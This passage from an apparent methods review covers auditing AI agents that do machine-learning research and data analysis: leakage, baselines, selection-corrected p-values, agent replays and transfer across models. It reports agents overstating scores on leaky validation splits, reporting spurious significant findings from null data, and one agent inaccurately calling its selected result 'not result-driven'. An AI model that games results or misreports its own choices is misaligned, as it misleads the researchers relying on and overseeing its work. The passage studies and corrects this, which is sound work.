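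In the financial study, agents had to predict results over 20-day periods, and neighbouring periods overlapped. If an agent chose validation periods at random, some of the training data contained nearly the same information as the validation data. In 26 of the 28 runs where this happened, the agent claimed a score more than 0.2 above the one it received. Where the instructions required a gap between training and validation periods, no claim was more than 0.049 too high. Several agents running on the stronger models, Opus and Fable, noticed the problem themselves. Where agents could choose, Sonnet used random periods in 18 of 35 runs, Opus in five and Fable in none.

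*LeakBench* (2026) automates part of the audit for models that predict patients' risks. The main danger with these models is that they may use information a hospital would not yet have when it needs the prediction. The program traces each input to its source and fails the model if any source is unrecorded. The researchers also test the program on known failures, which is a useful precaution for any audit because a program that misses leaks planted on purpose will probably miss others.

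AI agents can also do audits if they have good records to work from. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system that saves its steps in a structured form. In its tests, auditing agents checked 50 claims from this system and 50 from each of two others. The audits were less accurate for the other two, one of which had left its logs, code and results in an unstructured folder. *SemPipes* (2026) reports leakage in several programs written by AIDE, one of the agents that Zou and colleagues tested. It also reports that most benchmarks do not publish the agents' final code, so there is often nothing to audit.

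Reading the final code is not enough to find every leak. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) distinguishes three kinds: mixing of training and test data, published solutions that the agent finds to its task, and test material in the language model's pretraining data. An auditor can often find the first kind in the code. Checking whether the agent looked up a solution requires a log of its web searches and the contents of any memory it kept from earlier tasks. These records would not show whether the language model had memorised the test during pretraining, which is why examples newer than the model are valuable.

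If an audit finds a leak, the next step is to remove it and run the method again, since part of the gain may be real. If the audit finds nothing, it may still have missed a leak, though this is less likely the more thorough it was.

An ablation tests whether the part of a method that supposedly explains a gain is responsible for it, by removing that part and measuring how much of the gain is lost. For the EM posterior method, an engineer could shuffle the strong model's opinions among the examples, so that the method runs as before but with useless information. If the gain remained, it would have to come from something else, such as a longer training run. If the gain disappeared, the opinions would matter, though they might still reflect a flaw in the data.

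Ablations need as many seeds as any other comparison. If two parts do the same job, removing either one changes little, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that neither is needed. An ablation can also make a part seem more important than it is, because settings tuned for the full method may suit the reduced one badly. Retuning after each removal avoids this second problem but takes more compute.

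Trivial baselines test whether a much simpler procedure would get the same score. One always gives the most common answer, and another uses only part of the input. *DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could solve a substantial portion of the tasks in existing data-science benchmarks without the data. A high score on such a task is poor evidence that an agent analysed the data well. For training methods, the most informative simple baseline is often the old method with better settings. *Automating ML for Science* includes a baseline that only tunes settings such as the learning rate. If a new method beats the published baseline by five points but only matches the tuned one, the agent has found better settings for the old method. That may still be useful, but there is no new technique to transfer.

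Trivial baselines can rule out only the shortcuts that somebody thought to try, and an agent may find others, as one did on Wen and colleagues' code data. Reading the winning method and testing any suspicious part as a separate baseline takes longer than running a standard list of baselines, but it is more likely to catch such a shortcut.

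## How can a result chosen after a search get a valid p-value?

When a method has passed an audit, people usually want to know whether chance could have produced its gain. The standard tool for this is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. If researchers fix the claim before looking at the data, a valid test gives p < 0.05 in at most 5% of the cases where there is no effect, but false positives can be far more common if the data helped to choose the claim.

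Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, give an example. Many research groups each measure one quantity, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, and test whether it differs from zero only if the measurement is above 1 or below −1. The usual test counts anything beyond ±1.96 as significant. If every true value is zero, 5% of all measurements lie that far out. But the groups test only the 32% of measurements beyond ±1, so about 16% of their tests give a false positive. Raising the cutoff to 2.41 would bring the rate among the tested measurements back to 5%. An agent that reports the best of 700 methods filters its results much more strictly than these groups do.

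### Splitting, listing and conditioning

The simplest remedy is data splitting, which means choosing the claim on one part of the data and testing it on the rest, as with a sealed test set. The second part played no role in the choice, so an ordinary p-value computed on it is valid however the agent searched. Fithian and colleagues point out that splitting leaves less data for both the search and the test, and that some data, such as time series, don't split into independent parts. Suppose there are 1,000 test items, and the method and baseline differ in correctness on a fifth of them. A test on all 1,000 has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 4.0 points. If the search uses half of the items, the gain has to be 5.6 points for the same chance of detection.

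Another approach uses the same data for the search and the test but requires enough evidence to cover every claim the researcher could have chosen. With a list of K claims, the Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by K. The economist Halbert White's "reality check", published in 2000, is a more refined way to test whether the best of many candidates beats a benchmark. It resamples the test data many times and each time records the largest gain any candidate makes over its own original result. The p-value is the share of resamples in which that gain is at least as large as the winner's lead over the benchmark in the original data. Because all candidates are scored on the same resamples, the results of similar candidates rise and fall together, and the winner needs a smaller lead than under Bonferroni.

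Suppose a baseline has a known accuracy of 70%, and an agent picks the best of 700 listed methods on 1,000 items. A single method named in advance would need a lead of about 2.4 points to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. With a Bonferroni correction, the best of 700 needs a lead of about 5.5 points. If the errors in any two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.75, the reality check requires only about 4.4.

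*Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) extends the idea of a list to linear regression, where researchers often try many combinations of variables. A variable's coefficient means something different depending on which other variables are in the model, so 20 variables give about 10.5 million possible coefficients. The method widens the confidence intervals until they hold for all of these coefficients at once. The intervals are then valid however researchers choose among the coefficients, even if they choose informally after seeing the results. The method assumes normally distributed errors of equal variance and a good independent estimate of that variance. With p variables, the width of the intervals can grow as slowly as √(log p) or as fast as √p. *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (2020) adds that the widening factor has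 no general formula, so researchers must approximate it by simulation.

Fithian and colleagues prefer to condition on the selection. They measure how extreme the data are among only the datasets that would have led to the same claim, which is how they get the cutoff of 2.41 above. A measurement of 2.2 has an ordinary p-value of 0.028, but among measurements beyond ±1, its p-value is 0.028/0.317, or 0.088. The test ignores the fact that the measurement passed the filter and uses only how far past the filter it went. Data splitting ignores everything in the first part of the data. *Multicarving for high-dimensional post-selection inference* (2020) explains that this is more than the theory requires. Conditioning can therefore detect smaller effects.

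The difficulty is knowing which datasets would have led to the same claim. Lee and colleagues worked out this set in 2016 for the lasso, a regression method that selects variables by setting many coefficients to exactly zero. For other procedures, nobody can write the set down. *Flexible Selective Inference with Flow-based Transport Maps* (2025) handles such cases by learning the relevant distribution, but this requires simulating whole datasets in which the claim is false.

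### Why an agent's search has no complete list

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often AI agents report false positives when they are free to search. They simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of the nine outcomes, each measured after 6 and 12 months. They prompted the agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, measurement date, group of participants and control variables. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant p-value in 54% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

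Some of these reports were more honest than the percentages suggest. In more than half of their significant reports, the two Claude models wrote in the opening that the finding did not hold up, for example because it failed a correction for multiple tests. Sol did so in 18% and Luna in 1%. Nearly all the significant reports from Sol, Sonnet and Opus contained such a correction somewhere, typically for more than 300 tests. But the agents never returned the corrected p-value as their finding.

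The agents' corrections would not have been reliable anyway. A correction over a list of analyses is valid only if the list is fixed in advance and contains every analysis the agent might have reported on any dataset. The agents instead counted the tests they had run on the data in front of them. In another experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues gave Sol the data from a well-known study of minimum wages and fast-food employment. Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, so the finding was no longer significant. On random subsets of the same restaurants, it counted from 6 to 194. At least a quarter of those runs settled on an analysis that was not among the original 26, so its list was too short for the correction to be valid. Across all the runs, the researchers found 129 distinct choices, and correcting for any number above 37 would raise 0.027 to 1.

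It is also hard for a person to write the list. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, sorted the choices of AI analysts into fixed categories. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that about a third of 1,120 choices fitted none of those categories. The list is probably even harder to write for an agent that writes new training methods. Its log shows the 700 methods it tried, but no one knows which others it would have tried if the scores had been different.

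Even with a complete list of the analyses an agent tried, correcting for their number may not protect a reader who sees only one report. Suppose an agent has two analyses and reports A unless B has a p-value below 0.01, in which case it reports B. If there are no effects, B appears in 1% of reports, and all of those are false positives. They still look significant after a Bonferroni correction, which doubles their p-values to at most 0.02. The correction controls the error rate across all the agent's reports, but not among the reports of B. Calculating the p-value conditional on B having been selected would control that error rate too.

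### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues make up for the missing description of the agent's choices by running the agent again. A fresh copy of an agent can start over on different data with the same prompt, whereas a person cannot forget data they have already seen. The procedure has six steps.

1. The agent analyses the full dataset, reports one analysis with a p-value p, and saves code that reruns only that analysis.
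2. A program draws random subsets of the data, for example a tenth of the participants each, and runs the saved code on every subset.
3. It sorts the subsets into a favourable group, where the saved analysis gives a p-value of p or less, and an unfavourable group with all the others.
4. A fresh copy of the agent analyses each subset from the beginning, using the original prompt.
5. Once a copy has committed to its own analysis, it reads a description of the original one and judges whether the two have the same statistical model and null hypothesis.
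6. If a₁ is the share of matches in the favourable group and a₀ the share in the unfavourable group, the corrected p-value is

p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀).

The ratio of the corrected to the original p-value is the selection multiplier, λ. It compares how often the agent picks the analysis when the result looks at least this good with how often it picks it overall:

λ(p) = P(selected | p-value ≤ p) / P(selected).

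The corrected p-value is p·λ(p). If there is no effect, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance of a value of p or less is p. By Bayes' rule, that chance becomes p·λ(p) among the datasets on which the agent selects the analysis. If the agent ignores the results when it selects, the multiplier λ(p) is 1 and the p-value needs no correction.

Gunsilius and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that chooses between two analyses. It picks the first with probability 1 − p, where p is that analysis's p-value, so a smaller p-value makes the choice more likely. When there is no effect, 1 − p averages 1/2, so the agent picks the first analysis half of the time. Among datasets where the first analysis has a p-value of u or less, the agent picks it with probability 1 − u/2. Dividing this by 1/2 gives a multiplier of 2 − u, so the corrected p-value is u(2 −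 u). A reported p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.0975, which means that an uncorrected test at the 5% level gives a false positive in 9.75% of the cases where the agent selected the first analysis when there is no effect. For a result to be significant at 5% after the correction, the reported p-value has to be about 0.025 or less.

The researchers also tried the procedure on survey data about immigration and support for the welfare state. GPT-6-Luna, asked for the most compelling finding, ran the same regression for six outcomes and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate", which had p = 0.0123. The fresh copies matched this analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsets and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, or 15.8% and 6.4%. The corrected p-value is therefore

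0.0123 × 0.158 / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064) ≈ 0.030,

with a multiplier of about 2.4. The agent had selected its result, but the result remained significant. In its log, the agent had described its search as a check of breadth, "not a result-driven decision", which suggests that an agent's own account of its choices is a poor substitute for measuring them.

### What the correction achieves and what it costs

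The table shows how often GPT-6-Luna's results were significant before and after the correction. For the real studies, the researchers shuffled the treatment or invented one, so there was no effect to find. The last two rows add a true effect on employment after 12 months.

| Data | Replays per analysis | Significant as reported | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effect | 240 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
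| Simulated trial, no effect | 640 | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Three real studies, no effect | 240 | 97.1% | 5.9% |
| Simulated trial, effect of 6.2 points | 240 | 100% | 49.5% |
| Simulated trial, effect of 9.6 points | 240 | 100% | 87.9% |

This is a large improvement, but the rates are near 5% partly because the researchers counted trials where the method could give no answer as not significant. This happened in 19 of the 99 simulated trials without an effect, where no replay in either group chose the original analysis. Replays chose the original analysis only about 0.3% of the time when it looked unfavourable, so the median multiplier was 19 with 640 replays. The correction also misses real effects more often than a test of employment fixed in advance, which would have detected the smaller effect 79% of the time and the larger one 99%. Part of this difference arises because the agent occasionally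 reported an outcome that the programme did not affect.

The multiplier depends on the task as well as the model. On the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of 1.00. It usually did not lead with the most striking result, and it chose the same analysis in about 90% of replays whether or not the result looked good. But the same model reported significant findings in 74% of the simulated trials that had no true effect. A multiplier measured on one task therefore can't be used as a standard correction for a model.

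The method assumes that the original p-value would have been valid if the analysis had been fixed in advance, so it does not correct for a leak or a bug. It also assumes that the agent reports its analysis faithfully and judges matches correctly. In the minimum-wage study, a stronger model checked the matches. The prompt also must not depend on the data. If a person reads the first results and rewrites the instructions, replaying only the agent leaves out the person's part in the selection.

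Stable selection is a more demanding assumption. The replays use only a fraction of the data, but their multiplier has to be large enough for the full dataset. An agent might choose its analysis because of another modest effect that is visible among 2,000 participants but lost in the noise among 200. More replays would only measure the wrong multiplier more precisely. The agent also has to choose the same analysis reasonably often, and with a prompt like "find me something interesting", it might never choose it again.

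Replays are expensive because the agent has to repeat its whole search each time. In some of the experiments, choosing an analysis took up to 157,000 times as long as running it. The immigration example needed 1,000 replays and the minimum-wage example needed 3,000. Miao and colleagues report that one agent's analysis of similar survey data cost about $1.68, so 640 replays would cost about $1,100, which might be acceptable for an important finding in economics. Anthropic's search for a training method cost about $18,000, so 640 replays would cost about $11.5 million.

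For machine-learning methods, fresh test items are usually much better. A few thousand can confirm a two-point gain without assuming anything about how the agent searched. Replaying makes more sense when the agent has already seen all the data and no more is available, as with a survey of 46 countries. Gunsilius and colleagues also object that splitting the data limits the agent's flexibility, but this matters less when new items are easy to get.

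### The m-value

The m-value, short for "multiverse value", is Miao and colleagues' measure of how unusual a reported result is among the reasonable analyses of the same data. Let T be the result of an analysis, such as an effect divided by its standard error, and t the reported result. Then

m = 2 × min{ share of analyses with T ≤ t, share of analyses with T ≥ t }.

An m-value of 0.05 means that the result is among the most extreme 5% of reasonable analyses. A procedure called Agentic Bootstrap estimates this value. Agents with different personas analyse the same data, a program logs everything they try, and reviewing agents remove analyses with serious errors. For the immigration question, 60 agents produced more than 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 passed review. The set cost about $100 and can be reused for every claim on that question.

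Giving the agents personas, such as the pro- and anti-immigration beliefs described earlier, makes them explore more widely. In the main experiment, 20 agents per persona worked on each of four questions, about immigration, coffee, social media and gut bacteria. On immigration, the average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration agents differed by 0.020, which is 72% of the 0.028 gap between human research teams with opposing views. On the shuffled data, the agents' gap was 0.008, which can only have come from their choices.

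Reviewers could not identify the biased analyses by looking for errors. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 final reports, with no significant difference between opposing personas. In 78% of a sample of 40 reports, at least two of the three human reviewers found no major error. But the human reviewers often disagreed, so passing review is a fairly loose standard. This also affects the m-value, because the reviews determine which analyses are included in the comparison.

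A p-value describes how a result would vary with new data under the same analysis, while an m-value describes how it would vary with other analyses of the same data. A small p-value is evidence for an effect, but a small m-value is a warning that the result depends on an unusual analysis. A large m-value is not evidence that the effect exists. A report of no effect has a large m-value if every reasonable analysis finds none, and a false result can have one if a flaw in the data affects all the analyses.

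One human team in the immigration study reported an effect 12.2 standard errors below zero. Its p-value is practically zero, but its m-value was 0.03, because the middle 95% of the agents' analyses ran only from −5.3 to 2.9. By contrast, Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an m-value of 0.23 for the result whose p-value they corrected from 0.012 to 0.030. That result was quite ordinary among the analyses that agents considered, even though the agent had clearly selected it.

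The m-value also depends on which model generates the comparison set. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the persona experiment with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, they closely matched the original results. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in line with its persona. If personas no longer push agents into different parts of the space, the comparison set may become narrower, and some reasonable results could look extreme. Newer agents can still select results, since Luna also found significance in 98% of the trials without effects.

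Bertran, Fogliato and Wu also found that telling AI agents a hypothesis was plausible or implausible changed their conclusions only modestly, while telling them to search hard for support had a larger effect. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets, including one on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. In an earlier study of that question, 20 of 29 human teams found significant evidence of bias. Agents told to search hard for support endorsed the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told that it was implausible. An AI auditor rejected more than half of the analyses from agents told to seek support, compared with under a quarter of the rest. These rejections narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it.

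Telling an agent to raise a benchmark score is more like encouraging it directly than stating a belief to it. An m-value could still be useful for a finished training method if new agents, with no stake in the outcome, each designed their own comparison with the baseline, choosing the benchmark, the prompt format, the metric and how to tune the baseline. If the original agent reported a gain of 12 points and most of the new agents found about three, much of the 12-point gain would probably come from how the original agent set up its comparison. The typical gain of three points would still need its own p-value.

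### Items, seeds, datasets and models

A p-value describes how a result would vary if someone drew the sample again, so its meaning depends on the unit being drawn. The immigration data covered 154,921 people but only 46 countries. Gunsilius and colleagues drew whole countries for their replays because the level of immigration is a property of a country and people in the same country are not independent. Drawing individual people would have made the evidence look far stronger than it was. Machine-learning experiments also have several possible units to draw.

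| What changes from one draw to the next | What a small p-value supports |
|---|---|
| Test items | One trained model is more accurate than another on items from this source |
| Training seeds, along with test items | The method beats the baseline for this model and this training data |
| Datasets | The method tends to help this model on datasets of this kind |
| Models | The method tends to help models of this kind on this dataset |

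Most reported p-values and error bars in machine learning come from the first row, and they stay in that row after they are corrected for selection. Suppose Wen and colleagues had replayed their agents' search on random subsets of the chat comparisons. Every replay would have used the same Qwen models, whose untrained judgments happened to be informative. If the agents chose the EM posterior method because it suited those models, they would probably have chosen it on favourable and unfavourable subsets alike, so the multiplier would have been close to 1 and the p-value would barely have changed. That p-value would be correct for a claim about new chat comparisons and the same Qwen models. But the calculation never varied the model, so the p-value would be equally small whether the method helped Sonnet 4, did nothing for it or made it worse.

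An invented example shows how much the two claims can differ. A method gains three points over its baseline on 10,000 items, and on a fifth of the items one of the two is right and the other wrong. The standard error is 0.45 points, which gives a p-value of about 2 in 100 billion. Even multiplied by 19, the p-value stays below one in a billion. An engineer then tries the method on four other models and measures gains of −2, +4, −1 and +1 points, each as precisely as the first. The average is 0.5 points. Treating each model as one observation gives a standard error of 1.3 points and a p-value of about 0.73. The original gain is real, but there is no good evidence that the method helps models in general. More test items would hardly change this, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences between the models.

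To get a valid p-value for a claim about models, the engineer has to sample models. Data splitting works here too, if the agent searches on some model families while others stay sealed. Splitting by whole family is safer, since three sizes of Qwen share much of their training data and are likely to respond to a method in similar ways. But splitting this way quickly leads to small samples. If gains varied between families as much as they did between the four models in the example, a test on four sealed families would reliably detect only average gains of about five points or more.

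## How can a gain tied to one model or dataset be told from no gain at all?

A method that gains five points on one model and loses five on another has the same average gain, zero, as a method that does nothing. To tell them apart, an engineer needs results from several models and datasets, arranged to show the effect of each model and dataset.

### Crossing models with datasets

In a crossed design, the engineer picks a few models, datasets and scales and runs both the method and its baseline on every combination, or cell. Each cell gets several training seeds of its own. (Statisticians say that seeds are nested in cells, because seed 3 in one cell has nothing to do with seed 3 in another.) A simple model of the gain in one run is

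gain = μ + M + D + S + I + ε.

Here μ is the average gain over all cells. M is the extra gain or loss that comes with a particular model, D with a particular dataset and S with a particular scale. I covers combinations, such as a method that needs both a large model and clean data, and ε is noise. Since the gain is already a difference between the method and its baseline, M is an interaction between method and model. It measures how much better or worse the method works on that model than on average, not how good the model is. A useless method has a μ of zero and no interactions, while a testbed-specific gain has at least one large interaction, though its μ may also be near zero.

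The table below uses invented numbers to show two methods on three models and three datasets, all at one scale. Each number is the method's five-run average minus the baseline's five-run average, in points. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, each number has a standard error of 1.6 × √(2/5), or about one point.

| Model | X on chat | X on maths | X on code | Y on chat | Y on maths | Y on code |
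|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +5 | +4 | +6 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Q | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| R | −5 | −4 | −6 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

Both methods have an average gain of zero. To see whether the cells differ by more than noise, the engineer squares each cell's distance from the average, divides by the squared standard error (here 1) and adds up the results. Noise alone would give a total of about 8 for nine cells, and a total above 15.5 only 5% of the time. The total is 6 for Y and 156 for X. The model averages of +5, 0 and −5 account for 3 × (25 + 0 + 25), or 150, of X's total, so X's gain depends on the model and hardly at all on the dataset. X may be worth using on models like P. There is no sign that Y has an effect on any of the models or datasets.

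The cell in which the agent searched needs fresh seeds and sealed test items, just like the others. Otherwise the selection effect will raise the score in that cell alone, which looks just like an interaction. With only one run per cell, the engineer also couldn't separate I from ε.

Suppose the agent found method X on model P with chat data, and engineers then tried it on model R with code. The gain went from +5 to −6. That 11-point loss combines the effect of the model, the effect of the dataset and the effect of their combination, and the total doesn't show how large each one is. One more test helps a lot: X gains six points on P with code, so changing the dataset did no harm by itself. Anthropic's April production attempt also covered only two combinations, which differed in both model and dataset. Such a test takes fewer runs, but it is much less informative when the method fails than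 when it passes, because a gain that survives both changes leaves no loss to explain.

The full grid takes 90 runs per method, even if each run needs only a small model. At large scale an engineer can usually run only one or two cells, and can use the small-model results to choose them.

### A program search with larger tasks as a check

Google researchers faced this problem before language-model agents were doing such searches. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that looked for a better optimizer, the rule that decides how a model's weights change at each training step. The program started from the usual choice, AdamW, and kept a population of 1,000 candidate rules. It repeatedly picked two at random, copied the better one with a small change to its code, and dropped the oldest rule in the population. Each search generated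 200,000 to 300,000 rules, but the program had to test only 20,000 to 30,000 because most of the others duplicated earlier ones. Testing a rule took less than 20 minutes on one chip. The training jobs the researchers cared about were sometimes more than 10,000 times larger.

The researchers also scored the leading rules on tasks about 500 times larger than the search tasks. At some point in a search, the score on the search tasks kept rising while the score on the larger tasks fell, which they call meta-overfitting. This began about 15% of the way through one search and about 90% of the way through another. Across 50 searches, those in which it began later tended to find rules that worked better on the larger tasks.

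A rule whose score falls on the larger tasks might have scored well on the small ones by chance, or it might really be better for small models and short runs. Rerunning the small tasks with fresh seeds would help separate these explanations. The larger tasks had both bigger models and longer training, so either could have caused the rule to fail.

The researchers chose among the rules by testing them on progressively larger tasks. Rules that beat the baseline on a task ten times larger were then tested on one 100 times larger. This saves compute, but it discards any rule that helps only at full size, as it would have discarded multi-token prediction. The selected rule became Lion after the researchers removed some unnecessary steps by hand. Lion keeps a running average of past gradients, combines it with the current gradient and uses only the sign of the result, so every weight moves by the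 same amount (apart from weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero).

Lion's ImageNet results form a small crossed design. The numbers are gains in accuracy over AdamW, averaged over three runs. Augmentation means training on randomly altered images.

| Image model | Without strong augmentation | With strong augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16, 22 million parameters | +0.58 | +0.57 |
| ViT-B/16, 87 million parameters | +1.96 | +0.65 |

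Three of the gains are about the same, and the larger model without augmentation gains over a point more. A reader might conclude from the left column alone that Lion helps more as models grow, and from the right column alone that size hardly matters. Chen, Liang and colleagues think that taking signs adds noise, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Augmentation has the same effect, which would explain why the larger model gains less from Lion when trained with it.

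On language models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters trained on a huge text collection, however, the researchers saw no difference in how well the models predicted text, although Lion's models did slightly better on average on benchmark tasks. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) later found that Lion was close to AdamW on language models but fell further behind as the models grew. Lion is therefore a machine-found method with a real gain in some settings and little or none in others. It was not overfitted to its small search tasks, because it also improved far larger image models.

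### Checking the premise before the run

A crossed design shows where a method works but not why, and it doesn't cover the next model. A premise check uses the proposed explanation of how the method works to predict what will happen on that model. The engineer identifies the feature the method relies on, measures it in the new setting, and writes down a prediction before training. The measurement and the result together are more informative than the result alone.

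| | The method gains | The method does not gain |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | The explanation passed a test it could have failed | A bug, bad settings, a weak experiment or method failure |
| Feature absent | The method works for some other reason | Expected if the gain is testbed-specific |

The lack of a gain in the last cell is evidence that the gain is specific to the testbed only if the gain on the testbed was well established, because a method that never worked would also show no gain in the last cell.

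The gain from the EM posterior method in the April study depends on the strong model's ability to overturn the teacher's wrong labels. If the teacher is right 70% of the time, the strong model overturns a label only when it assigns the teacher's choice a probability below 30%. If an engineer finds that this happens in only 2% of the new comparisons, the gain will probably be close to zero.

Sometimes a gain depends on the training setup. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that Muon, an optimizer that treats each layer's weights as a matrix, beat Mars, a variant of AdamW that reduces the noise in gradients. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse. According to Wen, Hall and colleagues, the likely reason is batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. On models of 130 million parameters, Semenov and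 colleagues mostly used batches of 20,000 or 100,000 tokens, while Wen, Hall and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier gradients, so a method that reduces noise can help more.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing both results. It would be more convincing if someone used it to predict the winner at a batch size that neither group had tried. An engineer can test an explanation of an agent's result in a similar way, by weakening the feature on the original testbed and rerunning the method. For example, the engineer could shrink the strong model's margins on the Qwen data to the size seen in production. If the gain disappears, weak margins are enough to explain the production result. If it stays, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

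Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied a similar check when they chose models for their August study of alignment failures. They used a model for a given failure only if its score on every relevant benchmark was between 0.05 and 0.9. A model scoring above 0.9 would leave little to fix, and one scoring below 0.05 might lack some basic ability that no alignment method could be expected to supply.

### How much retuning is fair

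A good method can look useless on a new model if its settings are carried over from an old one. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW, so using the same value for both puts one of them at a disadvantage. Baselines also need tuning. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. Many published twofold speedups were measured against poorly tuned baselines like this one, and none of the new optimizers was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

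Retuning can also create an apparent gain. If an engineer tries 20 equally good settings and noise has a standard deviation of one point, the best will look about 1.9 points better than it is. Trying 20 settings for the baseline as well gives it roughly the same advantage. Scoring both winners on separate examples with fresh seeds removes the bias from both. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, recommends that researchers report the values they tried, the number of trials, how they chose the winner and whether the baselines had the same budget.

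A reasonable limit allows changes to existing settings, within ranges and a number of trials fixed in advance, but forbids changes to the method's parts. The April study used this rule in its transfer to mathematics and code. Once the engineer adds a component, or keeps going until the result turns positive, the retuning has become a new search and needs new test data. Giving each method the same number of trials is not perfectly fair, since a method with six sensitive settings needs more than a method with one. Some settings don't need retuning. When Semenov and colleagues moved from models of 124 million parameters to 210 million, they had to change almost no settings except the learning rate for sign-based optimizers such as Lion.

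Retuning can decide whether a gain appears to fade with scale. Wen, Hall and colleagues tested 11 optimizers on four model sizes and several amounts of data, tuning each optimizer separately. They measured speedup as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount the new optimizer used. The best optimizers had a speedup of up to 1.4 on the smallest models but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. They extrapolated that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion parameters. But for a given model size, the speedup of several optimizers grew with the amount of data. If the researchers had always increased model size and data together, these two opposite trends would have partly cancelled.

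Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, reached a different conclusion after tuning each optimizer carefully at 190 million parameters and using formulas to set the learning rate and weight decay for larger models. With these formulas, Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they left the small model's settings unchanged, the advantage quickly vanished. The models, data and optimizers were the same in both cases, so the settings alone caused the apparent loss of the gain at scale.

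Their experiment shows that bad settings can produce what looks like a real interaction with scale, but not that this happened to Wen, Hall and colleagues. That team adjusted its settings using its own formulas, fitted to 12 smaller setups, and a full sweep for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters confirmed the prediction. A similar sweep for Muon would show whether its settings were equally good. The two studies also used different data and batch sizes. According to Qiu and colleagues, a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in the estimated compute. By that rule, speedups of 1.4 and 1.1 differ by only a little over 1% in loss, so even slightly worse settings could explain the gap. Running both sets of formulas on the same models and data would probably settle the matter.

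An unusual testbed can also distort tuning. The original experiments on the optimizer Sophia used a properly tuned learning rate for AdamW, but the code did not fully shuffle the training data. Wen, Hall and colleagues explain that this made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than on fully shuffled data. In their own setup, Sophia had no significant speedup on models below half a billion parameters. Running both optimizers with and without full shuffling would show how much of the original gain came from the incomplete shuffling.

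### Transformer changes that did not carry over

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 proposed improvements to the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. They tested them in a single codebase, mostly on a model of about 220 million parameters, and found that many did not help. They suspected that the reported gains depended on details of the original code or task.

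Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes. They trained every version of a 1.2-billion-parameter model on the same data with the same settings, and compared average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. They calculated the standard deviation from three runs of the baseline. Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven made no clear difference. After a correction for 19 tests, two improvements remained: Softpick, which changes how the model distributes its attention, and HybridNorm, which rescales the signals inside the network.

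Even these two results are less certain than the correction suggests, because the calculation treats the baseline's average as exact although it comes from three runs. Allowing for the error in that average raises HybridNorm's corrected p-value from 0.027 to about 0.11. Comparing Softpick's three runs directly with the baseline gives p = 0.0053, or about 0.10 after correction for 19 tests. This uncertainty doesn't change the verdict on the worst failures, which include a change that lowered accuracy by 16 points.

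On a model of about three billion parameters, HybridNorm's training broke down with all three seeds. Zhao and colleagues trace this to a known weakness of HybridNorm's design in deep networks. The seven promising changes that they could train at this size all still beat the baseline, but their ranking changed. One that had been within the noise on the smaller model came first on the larger. The larger model also trained on more data, so size alone may not explain the new ranking.

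This design is good at showing which changes help when added to an ordinary recipe, which is often what an engineer wants to know. It is much weaker at showing why the others don't help, because nobody tuned the settings for each change and the experiment did not include the setups in which the original papers reported gains. If a change makes no difference, the original gain might have been luck, the change might need different settings, or it might really help in the original setup. Rerunning the original experiment with fresh seeds and a tuned baseline would narrow this down for the interesting cases.

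The choice of metric also matters. The change that lowered accuracy by 16 points raised the loss on unseen text by only 2.4%, while another that lowered accuracy by six points raised the loss by 3.0%. An agent that searched by loss alone might have considered both changes nearly harmless.

### Autoresearch on 12 and 24 layers

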